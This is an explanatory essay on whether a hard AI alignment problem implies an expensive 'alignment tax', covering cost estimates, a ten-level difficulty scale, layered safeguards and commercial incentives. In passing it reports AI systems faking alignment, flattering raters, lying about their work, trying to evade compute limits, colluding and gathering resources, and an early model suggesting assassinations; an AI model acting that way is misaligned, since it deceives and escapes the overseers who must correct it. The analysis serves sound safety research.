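# Does a Hard Alignment Problem Require Expensive Safety?

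## How hard alignment is and what it costs are two questions

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems much more capable than people, and researchers disagree about how hard it will be. They also disagree about whether a solution would be expensive to use. A hard problem need not have a slow, expensive or crippling solution, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

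Some people expect developers to pay for alignment without being pushed to. An assistant that ignores instructions, or invents test results to please a programmer, is a bad product, and companies already spend heavily on fixing bad products. On this view, if alignment is hard, the research will be expensive, but developers will then put the solution into every system because aligned systems sell better.

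The other camp replies that customers pay only for the good behaviour they can notice, which might be called commercial alignment, and that a system able to deceive its makers could have plenty of it and still be dangerous. Making such a system safe might take years of testing, tight limits on what it may do, or a mathematical proof about its behaviour. A company that paid for all this alone would lose to one that didn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early estimate of the delay in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published on the reference site Arbital in 2017. He compared a project that cuts every corner with one that has the same ideas and similar computers but takes enough care, while still hurrying where it can, to have a better than 25 percent chance of success, odds most engineers would find appalling.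 He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50 percent more time, or two years more.

Paul Christiano, whom the podcast AXRP introduced in 2021 as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, has long aimed to make AI safe with less loss of capability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says he wants aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones, and he describes MIRI as more willing to settle for systems with very narrow abilities. In their summary, the interviewers describe his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise.

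Much of research planning depends on who is right. If cheap solutions exist, researchers should look for them, since developers will need little persuasion to adopt a method that adds a few percent to their costs. If none exist, researchers should work out the expensive methods in advance, so that they are ready when a law, a treaty or a frightening accident makes developers use them. Researchers who guess wrong could spend a decade reducing the cost of methods that were never going to be sufficient, or perfect a system so slow that nobody runs it while a usable one goes undiscovered.

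### Alignment and the alignment tax

Christiano defines an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not anyone can check. The word "trying" separates alignment from competence. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a calendar has made an honest mistake, while one that books the right flight only because it expects an audit is misaligned, however good its record. Christiano has called this definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what it means for a neural network to intend anything, but it does help distinguish spending on alignment from other spending.

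The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, time or computing power that an aligned system takes compared with an unaligned one, along with any performance it loses. Christiano used the term in a talk at a San Francisco conference in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* quotes him describing a "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and reports that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which presents the talk's main diagram, pointed out that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence. Money that a company spends on teaching its assistant to read calendars is therefore not part of it.

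Christiano saw two ways to respond. The first is to reduce the tax through research that makes aligned methods nearly as cheap and capable as unaligned ones. Researchers can look for ways to align an existing technology, such as today's neural networks. They can also advance a technology that looks easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs a person could read, until it can compete with opaque systems. The second response is to be willing to pay the tax. This is mostly policy work, either persuading a company to pay it or arranging for all its rivals to pay it too.

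Companies are less willing to take precautions before an accident than after one. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* suggests that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had taken more precautions with products that embarrassed them, if only to avoid the bad publicity. Before an accident, though, a faster rival seems the more immediate danger, and the precautions may prove unnecessary.

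The online forum LessWrong describes two limits on the size of the tax in its entry *alignment tax*. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes a system useless, and the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between, but that range includes almost every possible size.

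### What developers pay once and what they keep paying

A single figure for the tax would combine two costs that the argument needs to keep separate. Discovery cost is the one-off research effort needed to find a method. Running cost is what a known method costs each time somebody trains or uses a system with it.

Suppose a research programme costs $500 million and produces a method that developers use in a thousand training runs. The discovery cost stays the same however often they use the method, so it averages $500,000 per run. If the researchers publish, every developer benefits, whether a government, a charity or a competitor paid for the work.

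Running costs are less forgiving, and they come in several forms. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, priced some of them soon after the release of ChatGPT, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Computing power is the simplest. If a model is safe enough only when it writes two answers and a checker picks the better one, every request takes twice the computing, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers, but only on one task in ten, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gives 40, which counts the answer that the model would have written anyway.)

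Lost performance means that the aligned system is worse at something than the unaligned version. If an unaligned coding model finishes 80 tasks out of 100 and the aligned version finishes 76, the developer loses 5 percent of the finished work. Leike proposes to express such losses as the extra computing power the aligned model needs to finish 80 tasks. This works only where more computing power can close the gap.

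Alignment work can also delay a product. Leike recalled that his team took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. By the time he wrote, they could do it in three because they could reuse data and code. For a product that would earn $10 million a day, the six months saved are worth about $1.8 billion. He expected the saving to end once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, because the old method would no longer align them.

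The easiest cost to overlook is the revenue lost from forgone uses, because it doesn't appear on any invoice. A company might sell an AI agent for eight kinds of work but hold it back from two more, such as running a power grid and supervising other agents, because nobody can vouch for it there. If those two would have brought in 30 percent of the possible revenue, the company loses that 30 percent, even though the agent is as quick and cheap as ever at the other eight.

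Leike also estimated that InstructGPT, the model that came out of that nine-month effort, cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. That figure includes both one-time costs, such as building software for training on human feedback, and recurring costs, such as paying people to rate answers. He thought most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, although a company that has spent more on a larger model has reason to put more effort into aligning it.

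How large a tax a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch suppliers easily. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable, because those systems don't compete for customers. If such research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000 percent tax raises that to only 11 percent. An inefficiency that might be prohibitive as a cost of running a product can therefore be bearable as part of the cost of discovering how to align a model.

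What counts as "expensive" also depends on the kind of race and what rivals are doing. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. If the first very capable system improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive lead, then a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI instead takes over economic work gradually across decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a small disadvantage in price matters a lot. Kokotajlo offered these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

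### A scale of difficulty

The difficulty of alignment is how much people still have to understand before anyone has a sufficient solution, meaning a method that keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a range of possible difficulties, from very easy to impossible. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin divided that range into levels and named the technique that would be enough at each.

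| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no special effort |
| 2 | Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: an AI system adds ratings of its own, following written principles |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people judge work that they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI systems also doing research on how to improve it |
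| 6 | Oversight that includes interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | Theory that predicts how a system will behave before anyone builds it |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the technology behind current AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

At levels 1 to 3, feedback on behaviour is enough if developers apply it carefully. Things still go wrong, but visibly, so ordinary testing and patching can deal with the failures. In a follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), Martin cites an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing time. It did not try to hide this, and its developers noticed.

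Levels 4 to 7 make a more worrying assumption, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that a system that understands its situation and earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to produce whatever people will rate highly. Martin imagines an assistant that answers accurately whenever somebody could detect a false answer. But when it is asked whether a new economic policy will raise the deficit, a question no human expert can settle, it gives the false answer that suits its rater's bias. Better oversight, with AI help, could expose that assistant.

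At level 6 the system has some long-term aim and behaves impeccably until it can win, so overseers have to look inside it. At level 7 it can also disguise its internal workings, and researchers must learn what they can from experiments in confinement. Researchers already run a milder version of those experiments, deliberately producing misaligned behaviour in real models to study it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares this approach to biologists' use of fruit flies.

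Martin assumes that feedback fails altogether from level 8 upwards. This assumption comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which methods that worked on weaker systems stop working. Experiments would then come too late or give misleading results, so people would need the theory in advance.

Nobody knows which level describes the world, and good behaviour in today's models does not show what later ones will need. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes both points in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he also judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned. Martin placed the industry's 2023 practice between levels 2 and 3 and thought this was probably about what the models of the time required.

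In the discussion below Martin's post, Joseph Bloom doubted that it makes sense to describe the world by the tools that would work in it, when so many ideas about future systems are conjecture. Martin accepted that the scale is more useful for orientation than for science. John Wentworth objected to how the scale orders techniques. He argued that human feedback directly rewards answers that fool the people rating them, so a model that developers only prompt, without that training, might stay safe in worlds where human feedback fails. If he is right, prompting could work in harder worlds than human feedback does, even though it is cheaper.

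His objection shows why it is risky to infer cost from the levels. Martin does expect cost to rise with difficulty, and his definition of difficulty largely builds this in, because it includes the "effort" that alignment requires as well as its complexity. But he also allows that interpretability could be easier to achieve than scalable oversight, which is two levels lower. And one reader of the follow-up pointed out that Constitutional AI is more elaborate than plain human feedback but may be little harder for a company to use, because an AI system does much of the rating.

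### Safety with and without the benefits

Even at level 10, not building the system is enough to keep people safe from it. This takes no new understanding, but it gives up everything the system could have done. It is harder to find a method that keeps people safe and still gives them most of what they wanted from AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), separates two goals for superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than human experts at nearly every mental task. The first, Safety, means avoiding a loss of control in which AI systems seize power that nobody meant them to have and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second, Benefits, means access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. Carlsmith calls achieving both "victory" and achieving Safety alone "costly non-failure", which he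 would accept if necessary.

He adds that the benefits people would forgo include expert help with making the next generation of AI safe, so costly non-failure may be difficult to sustain. Victory also doesn't require superintelligent agents. People might get most of the benefits from narrower systems or enhanced human minds, though perhaps more slowly and at greater expense.

In a later essay, Carlsmith divides the challenge into a "problem profile", the technical facts that people can't choose, and a "competence profile", the range of such problems that a civilization could survive. Progress in safety research reduces what developers must give up to reach a given level of ability safely, which is what Christiano calls reducing the tax. Restraint by a cautious company or a government means accepting the tax. But some ongoing losses are part of the problem profile. One of Carlsmith's examples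 is how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to people. Nobody can choose how large that loss is, though research can measure it and perhaps find a way to avoid it.

Carlsmith requires safety to be "adequately competitive", meaning that its tax is low enough, given the rivals who actually exist, that no loss of control follows. He does not require "fully competitive" safety, which would need a tax close to zero to keep pace with even the most reckless developer. A 30 percent tax might ruin a careful company that has ten reckless competitors, but it would be tolerable for a company two years ahead of everyone else, or for a whole industry if a law imposed it on every developer.

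## Does a hard problem need an expensive solution?

People who expect safety to be expensive often start from how little anyone understands about aligning very capable systems. The step from there to a high price can feel automatic. Written out, the argument has four parts:

1. Alignment is hard, so people still have a great deal to learn before anyone has a sufficient solution.
2. Dangerous systems will arrive before people learn it. The methods available in time will have to make up for the missing knowledge with wide safety margins, restricted designs or extensive checking.
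3. Margins, restrictions and checks cost something every time a developer trains or uses a system.
4. Sufficient safety is therefore expensive.

Few safety researchers dispute that alignment is hard, and Hubinger titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. But difficulty alone doesn't show that safety must be expensive. A hard problem may not be urgent, and people fall back on margins and checks only when they have to act before they understand. Even then, these measures could cost something without being expensive. The argument for expensive safety also assumes that margins and checks work. If no amount of checking can make up for what people don't know, sufficient safety can't be bought at any price.

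### Half as long again, or two years

The best-known number in this debate is Yudkowsky's estimate of how much longer a careful project would take than one that cuts every corner. His Arbital page asks readers to vote on the proposition that the careful project will ordinarily take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, "whichever is less". The two-year alternative makes this a milder claim than a flat 50 percent.

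So if the reckless project takes T years, the careful one takes at least T plus the smaller of T/2 and 2 years. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one takes at least three. At four years the two limits are equal, and the careful project takes at least six. At ten years the two-year limit applies, so the careful project takes at least twelve. That minimum delay is only 20 percent, but two years could still be decisive in a race to superintelligence.

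Yudkowsky expected the true figure to be higher. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote later the same year, a security expert gives the same estimate for any novel system that has to withstand attack, and calls it a "very, very optimistic lower bound". Yudkowsky based the estimate on other kinds of engineering, such as space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, where he thinks delays of this size are normal. He doubted that any experienced software manager would believe a team could build a safe, partly superhuman intelligence in only 1.5 times as long as it would take to build one by cutting every corner.

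He also listed what might take up the careful team's time. The team might build a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. The team might refuse to run anything on another company's computers. Before each important action, people might question the system about what it expected to happen while colleagues examined its internal workings. When something strange happened, the team would stop and find out why, whereas a reckless team would try patches until the system ran again.

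The dialogue adds an argument that would apply to any method. If everyone has the same tools, a rival can copy even an unusually fast careful method, leave out the precautions, and finish sooner. This seems right, but it shows only that the tax is above zero. If a careful project spends the last of its 100 weeks on a safety test and its rival skips the test, the rival finishes a week earlier and the tax is about 1 percent. The argument also fails for any precaution that a product needs in order to work, since a rival who leaves it out has no working product. Yudkowsky's security expert answers that developers fix the bugs that show up in ordinary use, ship the product, and leave the holes that appear only under attack.

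The proposition requires only that the careful project have a better than 25 percent chance of success, so it sets a minimum cost for a project that may well fail. A *sufficient* solution could cost far more. Yudkowsky doubts that it would. He has written elsewhere that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain catastrophe to any real chance of survival, and that a team able to do this could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. *Safety tax functions* suggests otherwise for problems that people barely understand, where the costs of reaching one level of risk and the next may differ greatly. The two views may be compatible, because a team that had managed to align a superintelligence at all would probably have come to understand the problem quite well.

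The proposition also assumes that both projects have the same knowledge of capabilities, but it doesn't assume that the careful one has any knowledge of alignment. The careful project's extra years therefore include time spent discovering whatever it needs to know about alignment, as well as time spent on the testing and supervision that every later project would have to repeat.

In July 2017, Soares tried to imagine those years in detail in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. An invented company, DeepAI, has a system that it could push into rapid self-improvement within a year if it ignored the consequences. Instead, it tries to install an alarm that goes off when the system starts on a forbidden kind of thought. But those thoughts arise from interactions between scattered parts, so there is no single place to attach the alarm, and the team has to redesign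 the system. In another scenario, the team forbids all thinking about ways to deceive people, and the system loses its ability to ask the programmers clarifying questions. In a third, the team wants the system to ask when it is unsure, and it asks far too often or far too rarely. Each surprise could delay the team by months. Soares warns that his list is narrow and that the real trouble would start earlier, when the team can glimpse the system's hostile intentions but has no idea how to change them.

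Many of those lost months are discovery costs, which the next team needn't pay again if the first one shares what it learned.

Measuring difficulty in years hides this. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* measures difficulty by dividing the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI, if it waited until it was more than 95 percent confident of safety, by the number of years until AGI as things stand. AGI here means AI with general abilities at least comparable to a person's. The essay calls this ratio the alignment tax, and puts people who think alignment is trivial at about 1, the leading companies at 1.1 to 1.5, and many researchers at places like MIRI at 2 or more.

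Suppose AGI is ten years away and the ratio is 2. Researchers might spend the extra ten years on theory that leads to a method that costs almost nothing to use. Or they might spend them testing a method everybody already knows, and every later system might need the same tests. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would care a great deal which of these happened, but the ratio is 2 in both cases.

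### Strengthening every part

Yudkowsky starts with bridges to explain how ignorance leads to expense. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably longer than anyone required. Their builders did not fully understand what would make a bridge fall down, so they made everything much stronger than necessary. Yudkowsky notes that building a bridge that only just stays up takes good engineering.

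This view puts AI developers in the Romans' position. His modern example is the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Builders who don't know that the seals are the weak point have to reinforce the whole machine instead of just the seals.

The same flaw with the same fix can cost very different amounts to guard against, depending on how precisely developers can locate it. Suppose a system has 100 parts that cost $1 million each, one of them will fail, and a fail-safe version of any part costs $10 million. Developers who know which part is weak spend $109 million in total, a tax of 9 percent over the original $100 million. If they have narrowed it down to ten parts, they spend $190 million, a tax of 90 percent. If they have no idea which part is weak, they spend $1 billion, a tax of 900 percent.

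Engineers often find a design's weak parts by watching it break. Yudkowsky thinks that developers of very powerful AI can't do this, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. He has written that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which of their ideas were sound.

Strengthening everything may not work with AI, though. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate the risk for a developer who uses several protections at once. One method that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent risk. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, will all fail only once in ten billion times. But if all ten fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10 percent, and the developer has wasted its money on nine of them. Even a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all ten makes them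 no safer than the single method that fails 1 percent of the time.

Dung and Mai then examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven alignment methods. The conditions include a system that pretends to be aligned, AI systems that collude with one another, and developers who won't pay the tax. Three of the methods are cheap: human feedback, AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Almost all the same conditions defeat all three. The methods with the fewest weaknesses, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, are expensive. In iterated amplification, a person breaks each hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals.

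This gives the pessimists some support, since a developer who combines several cheap methods may get the same protection from each. But Dung and Mai also found a possible middle way, which is to combine debate with representation engineering. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, could expose a system that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, is cheap and should work in most of the conditions where debate fails. By Dung and Mai's ratings, the only technical weakness left uncovered would be that a system may learn the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behave badly in new situations.

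These ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They knew of no leading model trained with debate, and they left the cost of debate open. Still, if the ratings are even roughly right, the cost of safety to a developer depends on how different its safeguards are from one another as well as on how many it has.

### Hard to find and cheap to use

Yudkowsky distinguishes the difficulty of alignment from the time it adds to a project. In 2017, he wrote that alignment could be easy in theory and a careful project could still take 50% longer, because its team would have to make sure that brand-new software had the "easy" property the first time it ran, under conditions that nobody could fully test beforehand.

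But he also thinks that if researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He draws a comparison with a small change in the design of neural networks. A network passes signals through many layers, each of which applies a simple function to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth S-shaped curve. During training, a correction travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of that curve, which is at most 1/4. After ten layers, ignoring the network's other numbers, less than a millionth of the correction remains, so the early layers hardly learn. The replacement, called ReLU, is max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive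 input, so multiplying by it doesn't shrink the correction. ReLU is simpler than the sigmoid, needs less computing and works much better in deep networks, yet researchers took decades to settle on it.

If alignment has a simple solution comparable to ReLU, finding it could take enormous effort, but using it could cost almost nothing. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from the future might well contain such a method, but that nobody will find it in time. His pessimism about cost therefore depends on limited time as well as the difficulty of the problem.

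Researchers have proposed methods with every combination of difficulty and running cost. The table gives one example of each, but a method's inclusion doesn't mean it is sufficient.

| | Cheap to run | Expensive to run |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Human feedback, now a routine part of training language models | A person approves every important action that an AI system takes |
| Hard to find | A calculation, from a model's internal structure, of how often it will cause a disaster | Scientist AI, which needs a new way of training and would probably be less capable |

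Human approval needs no new theory, but people read slowly and their time is expensive. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so a company could make the discovery and still not want to use it.

The disaster calculation is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a hard problem needs an expensive solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of how neural networks behave, aims to do this calculation. The obvious way to learn how often a model does something terrible is to run it many times and count, but this takes an impractical number of runs when the event is rare. Understanding the model could reduce that number. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares the problem to a combination lock, where someone who knows the first digit is 8 has only a tenth as many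 combinations to try.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) works through an example. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The disaster then happens once in 10^18 runs, so somebody who runs the model and counts disasters will need about 10^18 runs to see one. At a thousandth of a second per run, one computer would take roughly 32 million years. Somebody who knows about the three conditions can instead test each separately, using about three million runs per condition, and multiply the estimated probabilities. The same computer would finish in two and a half hours.

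The whole saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the disaster happens once in a million runs, a trillion times more often than calculated. ARC therefore can't assume independence and has to look for evidence of it in the model's workings. It hopes to do this by watching a model during training and recording structure as it forms. It would then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, including behaviour that no test has produced, and keep training the model until the estimate was low enough. ARC hopes that the resulting alignment tax would be "manageable".

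None of this is close to practical use. In 2026 ARC had an algorithm that could estimate the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than running the network repeatedly, but only on average across networks with random settings. Trained models have a lot of structure, and ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use it. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet". If it succeeds, very difficult theory will have made safety much cheaper.

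### How much people can learn in time

Developers use checks and restrictions to make up for what they don't know, so how many they need depends on what researchers can learn before dangerous systems arrive. Yudkowsky thinks researchers will learn too little, because ideas like ReLU take decades to find. One reader objected that insights arrive at random, so an idea that takes decades on average may still turn up next year. Another replied that a clean solution would probably need several insights.

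An example illustrates both points. Suppose an insight takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. The chance of having it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15 percent, and the chance within 30 years is 63 percent. If a cheap method needs three such insights, and they arrive independently, the chance of having all three is about 0.4 percent within five years and 25 percent within 30.

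The problem is equally hard whether developers have five years or 30 to solve it. With five years, they will almost certainly have to rely on an expensive solution, if a sufficient one is available. With 30, they have a one-in-four chance of avoiding an expensive solution. A treaty that delayed dangerous systems could therefore lower the eventual running cost of safety, even though the delay would be costly.

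Faster research would help in the same way. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers having AI systems do alignment research, which might fit far more of it into the years available. But AI could also speed up capabilities research, which one reader of the essay argued may be inherently easier to automate because its success eventually shows in objective measures, such as revenue or the production of chips and electricity, whereas people have to judge alignment themselves and may judge it wrongly. If that is right, AI could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems more than the discovery of the cheap method, and developers would depend even more on expensive safeguards.

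Sometimes no amount of money can replace the missing knowledge. Developers have to test a system in conditions where a failure wouldn't be fatal, then trust the results in conditions where it would. A system that behaves well only while it is weak would pass these tests no matter how many they ran. Soares describes a related problem, in which a team removes each symptom its detectors pick up until they find nothing, but the underlying fault remains. In cases like these, spending more wouldn't solve the hard problem, and the only sufficient method would be not to build the system.

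### Trade-offs that good understanding leaves in place

Even a great discovery might not eliminate the tax. The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks AGI will inevitably have dials with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other.

Some safety measures slow development or limit what a system can accomplish. Some testing is worth doing for commercial reasons alone, because it shows developers how to improve the product. Beyond that point, another month of tests makes the system safer but slows the company down, since the people and computers running the tests aren't building the next model. Requiring human approval also slows the work, because the system has to wait for people to understand its plans, and it can't carry out a plan that is too complicated for them to follow. Limiting a system's money, spare computers and internet access reduces the damage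 it can do, but also the good work. And a system that keeps strictly to laws and customs will pass up some actions that would have turned out very well.

A list of examples can't prove that spending more would make every possible method safer. Extra testing would be pointless if no test could catch the fault, but developers who knew this would have good reason not to release the system, which would cost more than any test. Extra testing would also be pointless if everyone were already certain that the method worked, but such certainty is hard to imagine for the first system of its kind.

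Byrnes concludes that researchers shouldn't reject a proposal merely because it has a dial, but should ask how high the tax is at the safe setting. He would reject a proposal only if no amount of extra time, money or computing could let the safe system do what an unsafe one can, and the safe system were also too weak to help with safety research. Among the remaining proposals, he prefers those with a lower tax.

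Some restrictions might barely reduce an AI's commercial value. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) discusses the old thought experiment of an AI that kills everyone to fill the universe with paperclips. Such a system has to plan billions of years ahead. No customer today has any use for that, so a limit on how far ahead it plans would remove nothing a company could sell.

This works only if developers can remove the dangerous ability and leave the useful ones alone. Yudkowsky doubts that they often can. He points out that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns to drive one will let it drive the other. DeepAI had the same trouble when its ban on thinking about deception also stopped the useful questions. A restriction may barely reduce a system's usefulness if its builders understand the system well enough to separate its abilities,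 but it may cripple the system if they don't.

Developers could also concentrate their spending. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests reserving very expensive, very reliable AI agents for the small share of actions that could lead to catastrophe. If one action in a thousand costs 100 times as much as before and the rest cost the same, the total bill rises by about 10 percent. Companies already handle money similarly, giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests.

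The total cost depends heavily on how well developers can tell which actions are dangerous. If they can't get the share of actions they treat as dangerous below one in a hundred, the same safeguard nearly doubles the total. Gooen thinks some cases are fairly obvious, such as developing the most advanced models, and that companies could redesign other processes to keep the critical steps in one place. But this is the O-ring problem again, because concentrating spending keeps costs low only if developers know where the danger is.

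Checking only a small share of an AI agent's actions may keep the extra computing small, but waiting for people can still add a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes one action per second, and one action in a thousand needs a person's approval, which takes ten minutes. If the agent stops while it waits, a thousand actions take 1,600 seconds instead of 1,000, an increase of 60 percent. An agent ten times as fast would take 700 seconds instead of 100, an increase of 600 percent. So human approval adds proportionally more time as AI gets faster, unless the agent has other work to do while it waits or people come to trust an AI checker with most of the approvals.

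Koen Holtman, replying to Byrnes, argued that the best safeguards are those an outsider can verify, because a law can then force every developer to use them, whatever selfish developers say about the expense. Byrnes agreed that verification matters but did not think it made cost secondary. He pointed out that even though governments already enforce ordinary taxes, far more people would try to evade an 80 percent tax than a 0.1 percent tax.

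## The case that developers will want alignment anyway

Governments would have little to enforce if developers gained by aligning their systems. Researchers call this a negative tax: the aligned system is more useful than the unaligned one, or cheaper. The argument for expecting it has four steps:

1. An AI system that ignores what its users intend is less useful to them.
2. Customers notice.
3. Developers who fix the problem win sales from those who don't.
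4. Developers therefore pay for alignment just as they pay for speed or accuracy, because it is part of what customers are buying.

Christiano accepts much of this. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, he describes AI technology as a combination of some abilities and some success at getting the system to do what people want. He thinks people would not build AI systems if alignment were bad enough. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) explains how developers benefit from alignment. A company that builds a chatbot for its own staff gains directly when the chatbot does what the company intended. A company that sells one gains because people pay more for a helpful product, and because heavier use produces more data for training the next model.

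The sums could be large. Suppose an AI agent does work worth $100 per task but ignores its instructions in one task in ten, and each failure costs the customer $300 to fix. The average task is then worth $70. If the developer cuts failures to one in fifty, the average rises to $94, and the customer should be willing to pay up to $24 more per task. A developer that sells a million tasks a month could spend almost $24 million a month on the improvement and still profit from it.

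Companies report this kind of demand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that many of its early customers were businesses that wanted a model that wouldn't behave unpredictably or make up facts. He later told Fortune of "synergies" between the company's safety work and the models that businesses want to buy. His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei put it more bluntly in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Both are describing the appeal of their own product, but the claim is easy to believe.

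Customers also want capable products, and sometimes they have to choose between capability and alignment. In 2025 several companies released models that told blatant lies about their own work, and some users who disliked the lying switched to these models anyway because they were better at the job. That year OpenAI also withdrew an update that had made one of its models flatter people. So complaints have some effect, but customers may tolerate an obvious fault if the rest of the product is good enough.

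### How training from human feedback spread

The best example of alignment that developers want for commercial reasons is training from human feedback. Researchers developed it to align models, with Christiano leading the work at OpenAI, which later used it to train ChatGPT. Nearly all the leading developers now use it, or a version in which AI systems do some of the rating, though no law made them do so. The training can somewhat reduce a model's performance on other tasks, but a model without it is so awkward to use that leaving it out would be commercially foolish. Leike estimated that OpenAI had spent an extra 5 to 20 percent on InstructGPT, and the company got a far more popular product in return.

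The same training method can make models both more useful and safer. As Guest and colleagues point out, researchers have used it to make models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. Nathan Labenz, who tested the model between the two rounds, found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating specific leaders of the field.

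That early model was doing what its user asked, so a customer's wishes alone can't explain the second round of training. But a company also has a reputation to protect, and releasing that model would have been a serious liability. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a company to pay for some safety that the user doesn't want.

The popularity of human feedback is good evidence that companies will pay to remove faults that the people rating a model's answers can recognise, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to remove other faults. Human feedback was fairly cheap, and it improved the product within months. People remember it partly because it was a commercial success, while an alignment method that made products worse would have stayed in a research paper.

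### Windfalls, solar panels and market pressure

Some people in the industry go further and look for more methods of this sort, which they call alignment windfalls. A windfall is an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly) and to increase the company's profits within the next three to twelve months. An investment that helps with alignment but lowers profits over that period is a tax.

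Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, hopes its product is a windfall, meaning that it makes AI both safer and more profitable. Elicit breaks a research task into small steps instead of asking one large model for a complete answer. The steps are modelled on a systematic review, the procedure scientists use to find and weigh all the studies on a question, and each is simple enough for somebody to check. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they have good reason to pay for a process they can inspect. The public might benefit too, if developers could solve hard problems this way without building a single, opaque, very powerful model.

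Because of the twelve-month limit, a safeguard that costs $10 million this year and earns $30 million in the third year counts as a tax under this definition, even though it is a good investment. A start-up that might not survive until the third year would also treat it as a tax. Companies also can't pursue windfalls they haven't heard of. Start-ups tend to plan a month or two ahead, and one that did find a windfall would want to keep it from its rivals. So even on this hopeful view, somebody outside the market may have to discover and publish the profitable methods.

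Commercial incentives seem unlikely to produce some safety properties. A system that gathers resources and colludes with other AI systems may earn more in the short term than one that doesn't. A company that cares only about how its product behaves in everyday conditions has no commercial reason to look for behaviour that would appear only in other conditions.

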